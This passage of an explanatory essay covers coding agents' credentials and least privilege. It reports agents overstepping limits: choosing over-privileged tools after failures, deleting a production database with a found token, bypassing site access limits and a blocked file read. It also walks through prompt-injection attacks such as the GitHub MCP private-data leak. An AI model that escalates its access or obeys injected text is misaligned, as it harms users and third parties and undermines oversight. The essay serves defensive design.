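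Six of the eleven models tested chose a powerful tool in more than 30% of scenarios. Rates ranged from 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Models chose powerful tools more often after standard tools failed. GPT-5.2, for example, chose one immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one standard tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran all 544 scenarios in October on eight models and found rates from 1.5% to 63.4%. The five larger models ranked in much the same order as before, but Llama-3.1-8B fell from 55.9% to 12.9%, so a single model's percentage can depend heavily on the test setup. Without the artificial errors, the rates for two Qwen3 models dropped from 56.6% to 8.1% and from 63.4% to 6.1%,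 which means that these models mostly used more privilege than they needed when something else had failed, as the agent at PocketOS did after a credential mismatch.

The benchmark's main measure is lenient because it ignores any use of a powerful tool after the agent has tried each standard tool once, even though a second try would have worked. Kimi K2.5 scored 18.0% on that measure but used a powerful tool at some point in 87.3% of scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 7.9%, but it completed 19.9% of the tasks because it usually tried each standard tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. Stopping would have saved the database at PocketOS, though a developer may find such an agent tiresome.

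Written rules help, but not enough to rely on. When Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues told Qwen3.5-397B to use the least powerful tool and to retry before escalating, its rate on the main measure fell from 38.4% to 9.9%, but it still used a powerful tool at some point in 53.5% of scenarios. Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't solve the problem either. After Yang and colleagues applied one such method to Qwen2.5-7B, it refused far more harmful requests, but its over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. This is less surprising given that the benchmark's tasks are harmless, so the model has nothing to refuse.

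The results show that the behaviour occurs across many models and that its frequency varies greatly between them. The percentages don't measure how often it happens in ordinary work, because the tools were simulated and the test forced the standard ones to fail at first. Developers now have newer models, and neither study included Claude Opus 4.6, the model PocketOS used.

Agents have behaved similarly on real websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases, with minimal real-world impact, in which Claude worked around restrictions, including some that required a token or a fee to access data. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that in one evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 took working access tokens from a settings file that a local government's property map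 sends to browsers, and used them to query the map's server directly.

### "The user could do all this anyway"

Giving an agent its user's permissions adds no risk only if the token gives the agent no power that the user lacks, the agent is no more likely than the user to do harm with the token, and the user can answer for what the agent does. A developer might argue that the agent adds no risk simply because its user already had the same permissions, as Crane could have deleted his own database at any time, but that argument depends on all three conditions.

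The agent gains little or no new power. Crane could have sent the same request, and the Railway customer of 13 April did send one like it. But people and agents tend to use a service through different interfaces. Abdelwahab notes that people mostly use Railway's dashboard, where destructive actions are hard to do by accident and easy to undo, while agents tend to use the API. Crane also didn't know that his token could delete a volume, so he was unlikely ever to use it for that.

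An agent with a user's full permissions is more likely than the user to cause harm, even though it can do nothing the user can't. Suppose PocketOS had given the same token to a contractor and asked them to fix the staging problem. The contractor works a hundred times as fast as an employee, never tires, and knows the company only from its files. When one password fails, the contractor searches the files for another and tries it. Few founders would give this contractor the token just because the founder can already do everything the contractor can do.

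The expected loss from mistakes depends on more than permissions. Roughly, it is

*number of actions × chance that an action is a harmful mistake × chance that nobody stops or reverses it × cost of the mistake*

Permissions determine which mistakes an agent can make and how much damage the worst could do. The risk also depends on how fast the agent works and how well it knows the company. An agent with the user's permissions takes more actions than the user does, and its speed leaves less time for anyone to step in. If it worked at an ordinary human pace, a colleague might hear of its plan to delete a volume and object. An agent that knew the company as well as its founder does might never plan the deletion.

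Many of a user's permissions are harmless only because the user never uses them. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite one vendor's analysis, which found that cloud accounts had used only 1% of their permissions. An agent trying to get around an error may try some of the unused ones.

An agent could still make fewer mistakes per task than a person. Neither benchmark study tested people, and tired developers also sometimes delete the wrong thing. But even a low error rate makes a mistake likely over enough tasks. If an agent makes an over-privileged choice in 1.5% of the tasks where its first attempts fail, and the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one such choice in 100 such tasks is 1 − 0.985¹⁰⁰, or about 78%. Most of those choices would do no damage, as with the temporary tables.

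The user also cannot always answer for what the agent does. Approval prompts are meant to keep the user in charge, but Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of them. Nearly all the requests may have been reasonable, or people may have stopped reading them. In either case, a user who approves a command without understanding it has not really chosen its effects. The agent's mistakes may also harm other people. Crane accepted the risk of using an agent, but the rental companies that lost their bookings had no say in it.

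Comparing the agent to a contractor understates the agent's risk, because a contractor can lose the job or face a lawsuit, and would normally work under a separate name in the logs. The agent adds little risk of this kind when a developer reads each command before it runs and would otherwise have typed much the same commands by hand. It adds much more when it works unattended for hours with a token that covers production, which is how developers choose to work when they turn off the approval prompts to save time.

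## What an outsider can make the agent do through the text it reads

An outsider can sometimes use a developer's token without stealing it or touching the laptop, by getting the agent to act on the outsider's behalf. Coding agents read a lot of text written by strangers, such as bug reports, web pages and the instructions that come with software packages. Prompt injection is text in this material that the agent follows as if it were an instruction from its user. The service then receives ordinary requests from the developer's own machine.

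The software developer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, in which something a visitor types into a website runs as a database command. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that a language model receives the user's request and everything the agent has read as one sequence of text, and can't reliably tell which instructions came from whom. He distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which someone persuades a model to break its own rules. Developers who confuse the two may think prompt injection can only embarrass the model's maker, and overlook the risk to their own data.

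### The confused deputy

An agent tricked in this way is what computer security calls a confused deputy, a program that uses its permissions for someone who lacks them. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) bases the idea on an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which sold time on its computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file there. The same directory held the company's billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for its debugging output. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and allowed the write, which destroyed the billing records.

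Hardy's diagnosis is that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and no way to indicate which one it meant to use for a given file. A coding agent with a token is in much the same position:

| At Tymshare | With a coding agent |
|---|---|
| The compiler | The agent |
| Its licence to write in its own directory | The developer's token |
| The customer who named the billing file | A stranger who writes a bug report |
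| The file name | An instruction in the bug report |
| The operating system, which checked only the licence | GitHub, which checks only the token |
| The billing records | The developer's private repositories |

The agent is easier to misuse than the Tymshare compiler. Tymshare's customer was entitled to run the compiler and choose an output file, whereas a stranger with no right to instruct the developer's agent can still do so through text it reads. The stranger can also use plain English to request anything the token permits, while the customer could only redirect the compiler's output by choosing the file name.

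Hardy also points out that the code for writing debugging output was correct until Tymshare added the licence. Similarly, an agent that summarises bug reports may be safe until someone gives it a token that also gives access to private repositories.

Making the compiler refuse the billing file by name would have left other sensitive files in the directory exposed. Tymshare instead let programs state whose authority they were using, but some programs soon needed more than two authorities. Hardy preferred capabilities, references that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. The customer would have had no capability for the billing file, so the trick would have failed. The equivalent for an agent would be to follow any instructions in a bug report with only the report author's permissions. GitHub's MCP server instead sends the same token with every request, whichever text prompted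 it.

### The GitHub demonstration

*GitHub MCP Exploited*, published on 26 May 2025 by the Zurich security company Invariant Labs, demonstrates this risk to developers. The researchers set up a GitHub account with one public repository, which held a Pac-Man game, and several private ones, which held personal information. Anyone can open an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository, so they opened an issue containing instructions for an agent. Then, as the account's owner, they asked Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues.

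The agent read the issue, followed its instructions into the private repositories, and put what it found in a pull request on the public one. Anyone could then read the name of a private project, the owner's salary and their plan to move to South America. Claude Desktop asks the user to approve each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs says many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. The researchers, who sell tools against such attacks, ran this one on their own account. They showed that the attack worked but did not measure how often criminals try it.

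The attack succeeded with the server working as designed, according to DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the leak was possible because the server works with the user's account, so the agent could reach the private repositories as well as the public one. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa point out that a fine-grained token limited to reading the public repository would have prevented the attack.

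Invariant Labs argued that GitHub could not solve the problem by changing the server alone. GitHub has since added several protections, but not all of them would have stopped this leak. In August 2025, GitHub announced that its remote server now scans what agents send to public repositories and blocks any credentials it detects. The scan would probably have let the pull request through, because a salary is not a credential. In December, GitHub (2025) announced a filter, on by default, for text that a model would read but a person looking at the page would not see. The filter does not remove visible instructions.

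GitHub also introduced lockdown mode, which would have stopped the attack. According to GitHub's documentation, in public repositories it shows the agent only issues, comments and other items from people with push access (permission to change the code). But it also hides genuine bug reports from strangers, and collecting those is a large part of why public projects have issues. DevClass called an early proposal for such a filter interesting but crude for this reason. The filter doesn't cover web pages or software packages, and someone who stole a collaborator's token could still post under that person's name.

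### Permissions that are dangerous together

The agent in the demonstration listed the issues in a public repository, read some private repositories and opened a pull request. A developer might do all of this in ordinary work, so a check that examined one request at a time would find nothing wrong. The harm came from combining the requests in one session. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa describe the danger as "a property of what is held together, not of any single call". In the demonstration, the text of an issue influenced what the agent did next, and the private data ended up in the pull request.

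Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can trick an agent that has all three into sending out its user's data. GitHub's MCP server provides all three by itself, but a developer can also combine them without noticing by using separate MCP servers. The ability to communicate is especially easy to overlook, because even loading an image can send data out in the image's URL.

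Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this idea into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should work only under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. Property C is broader than the matching part of the trifecta. If injected text made an agent delete a production database, the Rule of Two would cover the attack but the trifecta would not, because no data would leak.

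In the GitHub case, removing any one of the properties would have prevented the leak. Lockdown mode removes A, but then the agent can't read strangers' bug reports. Removing C means making the agent read-only or having a person check its pull requests. A token that can't open private repositories removes B, and is the only one of these changes that lets the agent read strangers' reports and respond to them unattended.

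Withdrawing a permission halfway through a session may not help, because the agent still has whatever it has already read. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa would therefore count each property as present until the session ends and the system discards the session's contents. Invariant Labs suggests a simpler rule for GitHub, limiting an agent to one repository per session.

Coding agents often need all three properties. They work on private code, read packages and documentation written by strangers, and have a command line that can reach the internet. Meta's rule would require a person to supervise them, but people do this badly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that showed each of 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command among the usual approval prompts. Only 13.6% rejected it, while the auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.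 The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer at work. But Meta also warns that users may approve a warning blindly, and it describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege.

Auto mode now also checks whether a pull request would go to a public, private or trusted destination. A check like this covers both the source and the destination of the data, so it might have caught the GitHub leak.

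### Will better models solve the problem?

Invariant Labs tested a model from May 2025, and newer models are much harder to mislead. If an agent always ignored injected instructions, an outsider could not use them to exploit its combination of permissions. Several tests from 2026 show how close current agents are to always ignoring them.

The security company Gray Swan held a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 8,648 attempts succeeded, including some against every model. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and concealed it from the user in its final reply.

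Gray Swan also maintains a benchmark of attacks from its competitions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for two OpenAI models on 1,810 of these attacks, and The Decoder reports Anthropic's results on a Gray Swan benchmark. Anthropic commissioned a separate test from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 scenarios ten times each.

| Test | What the percentage measures | Model | Result |
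|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan competition | Successful attempts | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% |
| | | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% |
| Gray Swan benchmark | At least one success in 15 attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |
| | | GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
| | | Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| | | Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Trajectory Labs | Successful attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol, full access | 19.03% |
| | | GPT-5.6 Sol, automatic review | 5.83% |
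| | | Three Claude models, no added safeguards | 0.09% |
| | | The same Claude models, auto mode | 0% |

The improvement from one model to the next is large, and it continued in September, when Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) described Claude Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model yet on the external benchmark. But a single percentage can mislead. GPT-6 Astra's 99.79% resistance to indirect injections in OpenAI's own tests sounds much safer than an 8.5% failure rate within 15 attempts. The OpenAI and Anthropic results may also come from different versions of the benchmark.

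Competition participants succeeded in 2.51% of attacks on coding agents, compared with 4.82% on agents using other tools. Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, while a real attacker usually knows less. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the success rates as an upper bound for attacks that have to work in a single turn. But they also note that even a low rate matters when agents read thousands of outside documents a day.

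The zero in the last row is the best evidence that models and their safeguards could solve the problem. Even without auto mode, the 0.09% is about two successes in 2,160 attempts, assuming that each of the three Claude models faced all 720. However, Trajectory Labs optimised its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the test doesn't show what happens when an attacker adapts to auto mode. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that security researcher Johann Rehberger got Opus 5 in auto mode to run an attacker's code in up to 80% of his attempts, though Anthropic told him the behaviour was working as designed.

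In response to Anthropic's results, Willison (2026) agrees that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every action, but wants more independent confirmation that it stops prompt injection. He would rather find a productive way to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. Limiting access seems safer for a developer's token. A more resistant model makes a leak less likely, but strangers can keep posting issues until one works, and a developer can't test in advance whether the model will resist an attack nobody has tried. The developer can check which repositories a token opens, and a narrower token limits what can leak if the model fails.

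### A shorter life or a narrower reach

An attacker can also use prompt injection to steal a token. In November 2025 Willison described an attack that the security company PromptArmor demonstrated on Antigravity, Google's coding tool. Text on a web page led the agent to collect cloud keys from a `.env` file and send them to an outside address. The agent's file-reading tool had blocked access to the file, so the agent read it from the command line. A short-lived key would limit the damage from this or any other theft.

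In the GitHub case, the outsider did not need the token because the agent read the issue, opened the private repositories and published their contents, all while answering one request from its user. A token valid for an hour would have allowed the same leak, and its expiry would not have undone it. If the token had been limited to the public repository, the agent might still have followed the instructions in the issue, but GitHub would have denied it access to the private repositories.

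## Fitting permissions to the task

A token limited to one public repository would have stopped the GitHub leak. Such a token follows the principle of least privilege, that a program should hold only the permissions its task needs, and only for as long as it needs them. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). It is easiest to apply to a program that always does the same job, because somebody can work out its permissions once. But a coding agent may summarise bug reports in the morning and repair a build in the afternoon. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa point out that a fixed set of permissions wide enough for all of an agent's tasks will often exceed what any particular task needs.

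### Which tools, which calls, which data

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that a system should decide what an agent may do at each tool call, not only when the agent receives its credential. The argument is based on complete mediation, an older security principle that a system should check every attempted access.

Limits can apply at several levels. The last column of the table gives suitable limits for an agent summarising the open issues in the `example-org/shop` repository.

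| Level | What the limit controls | For the issue summary |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Which functions the agent can call at all | Listing issues and reading an issue |
| Calls | When and how often it can call them | During this session only |
| Arguments | Which values it can put into a call | `example-org/shop` as the only repository |
| Data | What it can read and where it can send it | Issue text, which can go into the summary but not to another website |
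| Sub-agents | What it can pass on to its helpers | The same two tools or fewer |

For this task, limiting the agent's tools would have prevented the GitHub leak, since a summary requires neither reading files nor opening pull requests. An agent that repairs code needs both tools, and its ordinary calls differ from a leak only in the repository they name. The limit therefore has to apply to the calls' arguments.

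The data level is harder to enforce because the system must track where the agent's information came from and where each later call would send it. Surapani and colleagues propose keeping a second record for this, alongside the record of who gave which permissions to whom, and checking both at every call.

A coding agent may split a job among sub-agents, which are further model sessions, each with its own instructions. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, a sub-agent receives the main agent's instruction in place of a user's message, so any task looks as though the user had asked for it. Claude Code therefore checks the task when the main agent hands it over, while the user's own words are still available for comparison. It also reviews the sub-agent's actions when the results come back, in case something the sub-agent read has hijacked it.

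### One task, three GitHub tokens

The issue summary needs only two of the roughly 40 tools that a classic token with the `repo` scope gives an agent. In Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa's example, the developer can reach 50 GitHub repositories, 48 of them private. That makes about 2,000 combinations of tool and repository, of which the summary needs two. The count is rough, because some tools don't act on a repository and some combinations are much more dangerous than others, but the task still uses very little of the token's power.

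GitHub offers two narrower credentials for the same task: fine-grained personal access tokens and GitHub App installation tokens. A GitHub App is a program that someone registers with GitHub and installs on an account or on chosen repositories.

| | Classic token, `repo` scope | Fine-grained token | GitHub App installation token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repositories | All that the user can access | Those the user selects, under one owner | Those named when a program requests the token |
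| Operations | Reading and writing code, issues and more | Those the user selects | Those named in the request |
| Lifetime | As long as the user chooses | As long as the user chooses, within any limit the organisation sets | One hour |
| How it comes about | The user makes it by hand | The user makes it by hand | A program requests it, for each task if necessary |

For the issue summary, either of the narrower credentials could be limited to reading one repository's issues. If that repository is public, a thief who copied the token would gain very little, because anyone can read those issues. An agent that misunderstood the task could not use the token to change any code, and an agent that followed an outsider's instructions could not use it to open the private repositories.

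Fine-grained tokens and App tokens differ more when the task changes. A developer who needs different permissions has to edit the fine-grained token in GitHub's settings or make another, whereas a program can request an App token with different permissions for every task. For fitting permissions to the task, this automation matters more than the App token's one-hour lifetime. But the program still needs a way to work out which permissions to request.

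### Services with coarse scopes

A program can't request less than the narrowest permission a service offers. Ordinary OAuth scopes are fixed names such as `repo`, which the service defines in advance for all its users. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains that dissatisfaction with such broad, static scopes led to an extension of OAuth called Rich Authorization Requests. Instead of a scope name, the program sends a structured description of what it wants to do. At a code host that supported the extension, a request to read one repository's issues might look like this:

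```json
{
  "authorization_details": [
    {
      "type": "repository_issues",
      "actions": ["read"],
      "identifier": "example-org/shop"
    }
  ]
}
```

The user can then approve this one operation on this one repository, and the service can issue a token for it and nothing else.

The extension supplies a format for the request, but each service has to define and enforce what it will accept. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, the product leader Vivek Vuppala adds that the organisation, not the format, has to decide what a user may delegate. A more precise request makes no difference if the service checks only which account a token belongs to.

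Services are narrowing permissions at different speeds. Cloudflare, which carries and protects website traffic, historically let customers limit a permission to an account or to a zone, which is roughly one domain and its settings. *Securing non-human identities*, by Hutchings, Bouhmad and Varley, announces that customers can limit permissions to individual resources, such as a single application behind Cloudflare's sign-in system, in several more of its products. Railway had no token limited to one kind of operation, so a customer could not give an agent permission to manage only domains.

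### The next task needs something else

Suppose a careful developer gives the agent a token that can only read issues in one repository. The next task is to fix a failing build, which requires changing code, and the task after that may involve a different repository. The developer can grant all the permissions the agent is likely to need in advance, or the agent can ask for more when it needs them.

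People who grant permissions in advance tend to grant too many. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite a 2022 study by Koishybayev and colleagues in which 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows (automated jobs that build and test code) had more permissions than they needed. A workflow follows steps written beforehand, so its permissions should be easier to work out than an agent's.

If an agent asks permission for each action, its user soon approves nearly everything. Anthropic reported in March that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission requests, the figure that Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa attribute to one vendor. In August Anthropic put the rate at 97%.

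Anthropic's experiment with paid testers suggests that people also pay less attention as prompts accumulate. The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's success rate stayed about the same regardless of session length.

Many users also write rules that stop the prompts from appearing. By June 2026, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had created at least one rule that lets shell commands run without approval. About 5% allowed every command. Another 43% allowed any command for an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can do almost anything the user can. Auto mode suspends such rules while it is running.

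An agent that asks for approval too often can teach its user to approve requests just to make them stop. NIST calls this consent fatigue and compares it to an attack on second login factors, in which a thief who already has someone's password triggers repeated sign-in requests on the owner's phone until the owner approves one. Approvals given out of fatigue also lose their value as a record, since they no longer show that a person understood and accepted the action.

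NIST suggests, among other things, that the user approve a "flight plan" for the whole job. Anthropic's data gives this some support. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People seem to read plans, although they may reject one because they dislike the proposed code rather than because they spotted a danger.

A plan is also only a prediction of what the agent will do. The agent at PocketOS began looking for another token after it hit a credential mismatch, so a plan written at the start would probably not have mentioned deleting volumes. The founder could have read such a plan carefully, approved it, and still lost the database, unless a separate program blocked actions that were not in the plan.

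### Approving one exact action

An approval can also be so loose that it seems to cover actions the person never considered. Anthropic tested auto mode's classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the classifier let about nine (17%) through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user said earlier as permission. For example, it might treat "Clean up the PR" as permission for a forced push, which overwrites the code's existing history. The sample is small and the classifier has changed since March, but people make the same error when they relay each other's instructions.

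Vuppala proposes tying each approval to one exact action. The idea came from a test of an agent that was supposed to file requests for access. When a tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was away and the deadline was the next day, the agent skipped the request form and tried to grant the access itself.

Vuppala's hypothetical example is an employee, Emily, who asks an assistant for permission to view a dashboard. It works as follows:

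1. The agent finds the dashboard in a catalogue of those Emily may know about, and shows her exactly what it will submit.
2. Emily confirms, and the system records the agent, her account, the dashboard and the one permitted action, which is to submit a single request for viewing access.
3. The request system compares the agent's submission with the record and accepts it once. If the reply gets lost and the agent submits the same request again, the system returns the original tracking number and doesn't create a second request.
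4. If the agent wants a different dashboard or a higher level of access, Emily has to confirm again. An approval that nobody uses expires.

Emily's confirmation lets the agent submit the request but not grant it. The person responsible for the dashboard must still approve it, and a service the agent doesn't control then makes the change.

The record is worthless if the agent can press the approval button itself. For risky actions, Vuppala would therefore require something an agent can't produce, such as a fingerprint or a tap on a passkey (a sign-in credential held on the user's device). On a laptop, an agent running under the developer's account may be able to operate the same windows as the developer, including the one with the approval button.

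A person also has to understand what they are approving. An exact request to delete a volume might show a long identifier and the agent's claim that the volume belongs to staging, as the agent at PocketOS had guessed. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa recommend building the explanation from facts held by a trusted component rather than from the agent's own description, which may be mistaken or may repeat an attacker's words. For a volume, the useful facts would be which environment it serves and when it was last backed up.

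Exact approvals don't solve consent fatigue and could make it worse, because a person can't reuse one for a similar action five minutes later. It makes sense to reserve them for rare actions that are hard to reverse. Vuppala's article describes a design but reports no measurements, so it is unclear whether people would read ten such requests a day more carefully than they now read a hundred ordinary prompts.

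### Writing a policy for each task

Another way to avoid constant prompts is to have software work out the permissions for each task. *Progent* (2025), by Shi, He and colleagues, describes a system that does this with policies, which are rules about the names of tools and the arguments the agent can pass to them. A language model writes the policy from the user's request, and an ordinary program outside the model enforces it at every tool call. In simplified form, a policy for the issue summary might be:

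```
allow list_issues  if owner = "example-org" and repo = "shop"
allow get_issue    if owner = "example-org" and repo = "shop"
deny everything else
```

If the agent follows an injected instruction and tries to read a file in a private repository, the program blocks the call because no rule allows that tool. The program doesn't need to detect that the instruction is an attack.

The model can also propose changes to the policy as the work goes on, and this is the risky part, because by then the agent may have read an attacker's text. Progent sorts the changes into those that narrow the policy and those that expand it. It does so with an SMT solver, a program that can determine whether any values satisfy a set of logical conditions. The idea can be expressed as a search for a tool call *c* such that

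*the new policy allows c, and the old policy forbids c*

If the solver finds no call that the new policy allows and the old one forbade, the change can only narrow the agent's permissions. Replacing "any repository of example-org" with `shop` passes this test. Adding a rule that lets the agent write to `shop` fails it, because writing there was forbidden before. According to Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, Progent narrows a policy automatically but expands it only with approval.

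Shi and colleagues report that Progent works well on two standard benchmarks for agent security, AgentDojo and ASB. The guarantee about changes holds however the model behaves, but only relative to the first policy. If that policy grants too many permissions because the model interpreted a vague request too broadly, the solver will not flag them. If it grants too few, the agent has to ask for more, and the user has to approve prompts again. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa note that estimates of what a task needs can be too broad or too narrow.

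Rules about a tool's arguments are hard to apply to coding agents, because one of their tools is a command line. A rule can easily check that a repository's name is `shop`, but it can't easily check what a shell command will do, as the interpreter rules in Claude Code show. The agent can also use the command line to bypass the policy if the developer's classic token is still in a file. Such a policy is therefore useful alongside a narrow token but a poor substitute for one.

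### Elastic least privilege

Progent's policy either allows a call or forbids it. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose "elastic least privilege", which gives each extra permission a price and shows it to the agent so that the agent can consider it when choosing what to do.

Earlier researchers had suggested pricing access for people. In 2004 JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, proposed a token representing the risk of letting an average employee with Secret clearance read one document for one day. Riskier access would require more tokens. In a later scheme, users paid for permissions out of a budget that expired at the end of each round. Its designers worried that so many decisions would burden users, and that users would spend whatever they had left just before the round ended. A coding agent can compare prices repeatedly without tiring, but the threat of an audit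 won't deter it, so a separate program has to enforce its budget.

In the new proposal, an agent has a small baseline of permissions, and a program called the issuer can lend it more for a limited time. In the published example, loans last at most 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing. The agent's owner sets an envelope, which limits what the agent can borrow. The organisation sets a ceiling, which rules out some operations altogether, such as deleting a repository, and some combinations, including the one in Meta's Rule of Two. Each loan, unlike the baseline permissions, draws on a budget, and when the budget runs out the issuer revokes everything it has lent.

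At any moment, the agent pays

*cost per minute = s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …)*

with one term in the brackets for each permission it has borrowed. The letters stand for the following:

- *w* is the power of the permission: 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration.
- *h* makes repeated requests more expensive. It is 1 for the first request. In the example, each earlier request adds 0.25, and this addition halves every 30 minutes.
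- *s* rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination. It is 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of the combination's properties that the session already has. Under the Rule of Two, with its three properties, *s* is 1.5 when the session has one of them and 3 when it has two. The issuer refuses any request that would add the third.

In this example, an agent has to fix a failing build in a public repository. Its baseline permissions let it read public issues, which strangers can write, so the session has one of the three properties from the start. At minute 40 the agent gets temporary permission to read the code, which uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. It finds the fault in six minutes.

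At minute 46 the agent borrows permission to write to a public repository. This is the second property, so *s* doubles to 3 for both the writing permission and the reading permission it already holds. Because the agent made another request six minutes earlier, *h* for the writing permission is about 1.22. The total is 3 × (1 × 1 + 1.22 × 3), or about 14 units a minute. At minute 52, having pushed its repair, the agent returns both permissions.

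| Plan | Permissions held | Minutes | Units per minute | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read first, return early | Reading | 6 | 1.5 | 9 |
| | Reading and writing | 6 | 14 | 84 |
| | **Total** | **12** | | **93** |
| Borrow both for 20 minutes | Reading and writing | 20 | 12 | 240 |

Most of the saving comes from returning the permissions early. An agent that borrowed both permissions at the start but returned them after 12 minutes would be charged 144 units, 96 fewer than the full 240. Reading first saves another 51 units, even after a surcharge of about 12 for asking twice. The surcharge is slightly awkward because it falls on the agent that tried to work with fewer permissions.

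Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa call the numbers illustrative. They chose the weights to make the model's behaviour visible and produced the example with a short simulation, so the 93 and the 240 come from the formula, not from measurements of an agent. The main open question is whether a real model would take the prices into account. The earlier experiments on tool choice suggest that a written instruction to prefer less powerful tools isn't enough. An enforced budget might work better, since an agent that exceeds it can't finish its task, but the model might instead save units by doing the task badly.

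A second simulation has the agent summarise issues in another public repository, where one issue contains instructions to collect the user's private code and publish it. Each minute, the agent borrows permission to read one more private repository, and its use of the budget rises from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute. By the time the budget blocks the ninth request, the agent has access to eight repositories. It keeps access to each for 11 to 18 minutes, which is long enough to read them. The ceiling stops the leak by blocking the pull request, because the session has already combined private data with strangers' text.

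The prices therefore serve to encourage an agent doing its ordinary work to hold fewer permissions for less time, which limits the damage it could do by mistake. They are not the main protection against an outsider, and Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa say their guarantees would hold with any positive weights. The prices can also alert the owner. In the simulation, the issuer gathers the refused requests into one message, which shows the owner that an agent requested access to 22 private repositories to summarise some issues, and most people would notice that even after a long day of approving prompts.

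The ceiling also blocks some legitimate work. A developer who wants to move private code into a public project needs a combination of permissions that the ceiling forbids, and starting a new session doesn't help if it needs the same permissions. Either the owner has to approve an exception, or a trusted step has to clean the material and pass it to a separate session.

All of this depends on the issuer controlling every credential the agent can use, which Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa consider their most demanding assumption. It fails on a laptop with tokens stored in files. Even if an issuer at PocketOS had refused to lend the agent any credential that could delete a production volume, the agent could still have found the founder's token and used it to delete the volume.

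### Reach and intent

Some security practitioners doubt that permissions are the right tool for agents at all. One commenter on NIST's post argues that permissions "control the reach but not what the agent does with the permission". Another points out that each authorisation can be valid while the work as a whole drifts from what the user asked for.

In one of Anthropic's internal incidents, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches", and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. In another, a user asked it to "cancel my job". The agent looked through the jobs on a shared cluster of computers, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it without knowing whose it was. The agent had the permissions it used in both cases, and an agent without permission to delete branches or jobs could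 not have carried out these requests.

Narrower permissions could have expressed part of what these users wanted, for example by covering only local branches or only jobs that the user started. But somebody has to foresee the ambiguity to write such a rule, and permissions can't make some distinctions at all. For example, permission to change the code in a repository allows a careless repair or a hidden back door as well as a correct repair.

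The objection is right about this, but that doesn't make limiting an agent's reach pointless. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent to a user of a shared computer, whom the operating system treats as untrusted. The operating system can't detect why someone opens a file, but it still keeps them out of other people's files, and this has been useful for decades. Pirch and colleagues examined four general-purpose agents of the OpenClaw type, which run on the user's own machine and can install new abilities. All four enforced file access at the same level of privilege as the part that processes incoming text, and several of the protections failed against fairly modest attacks. The study leaves out coding agents, which Pirch and colleagues regard as more tightly controlled, so its results may not apply to them directly.

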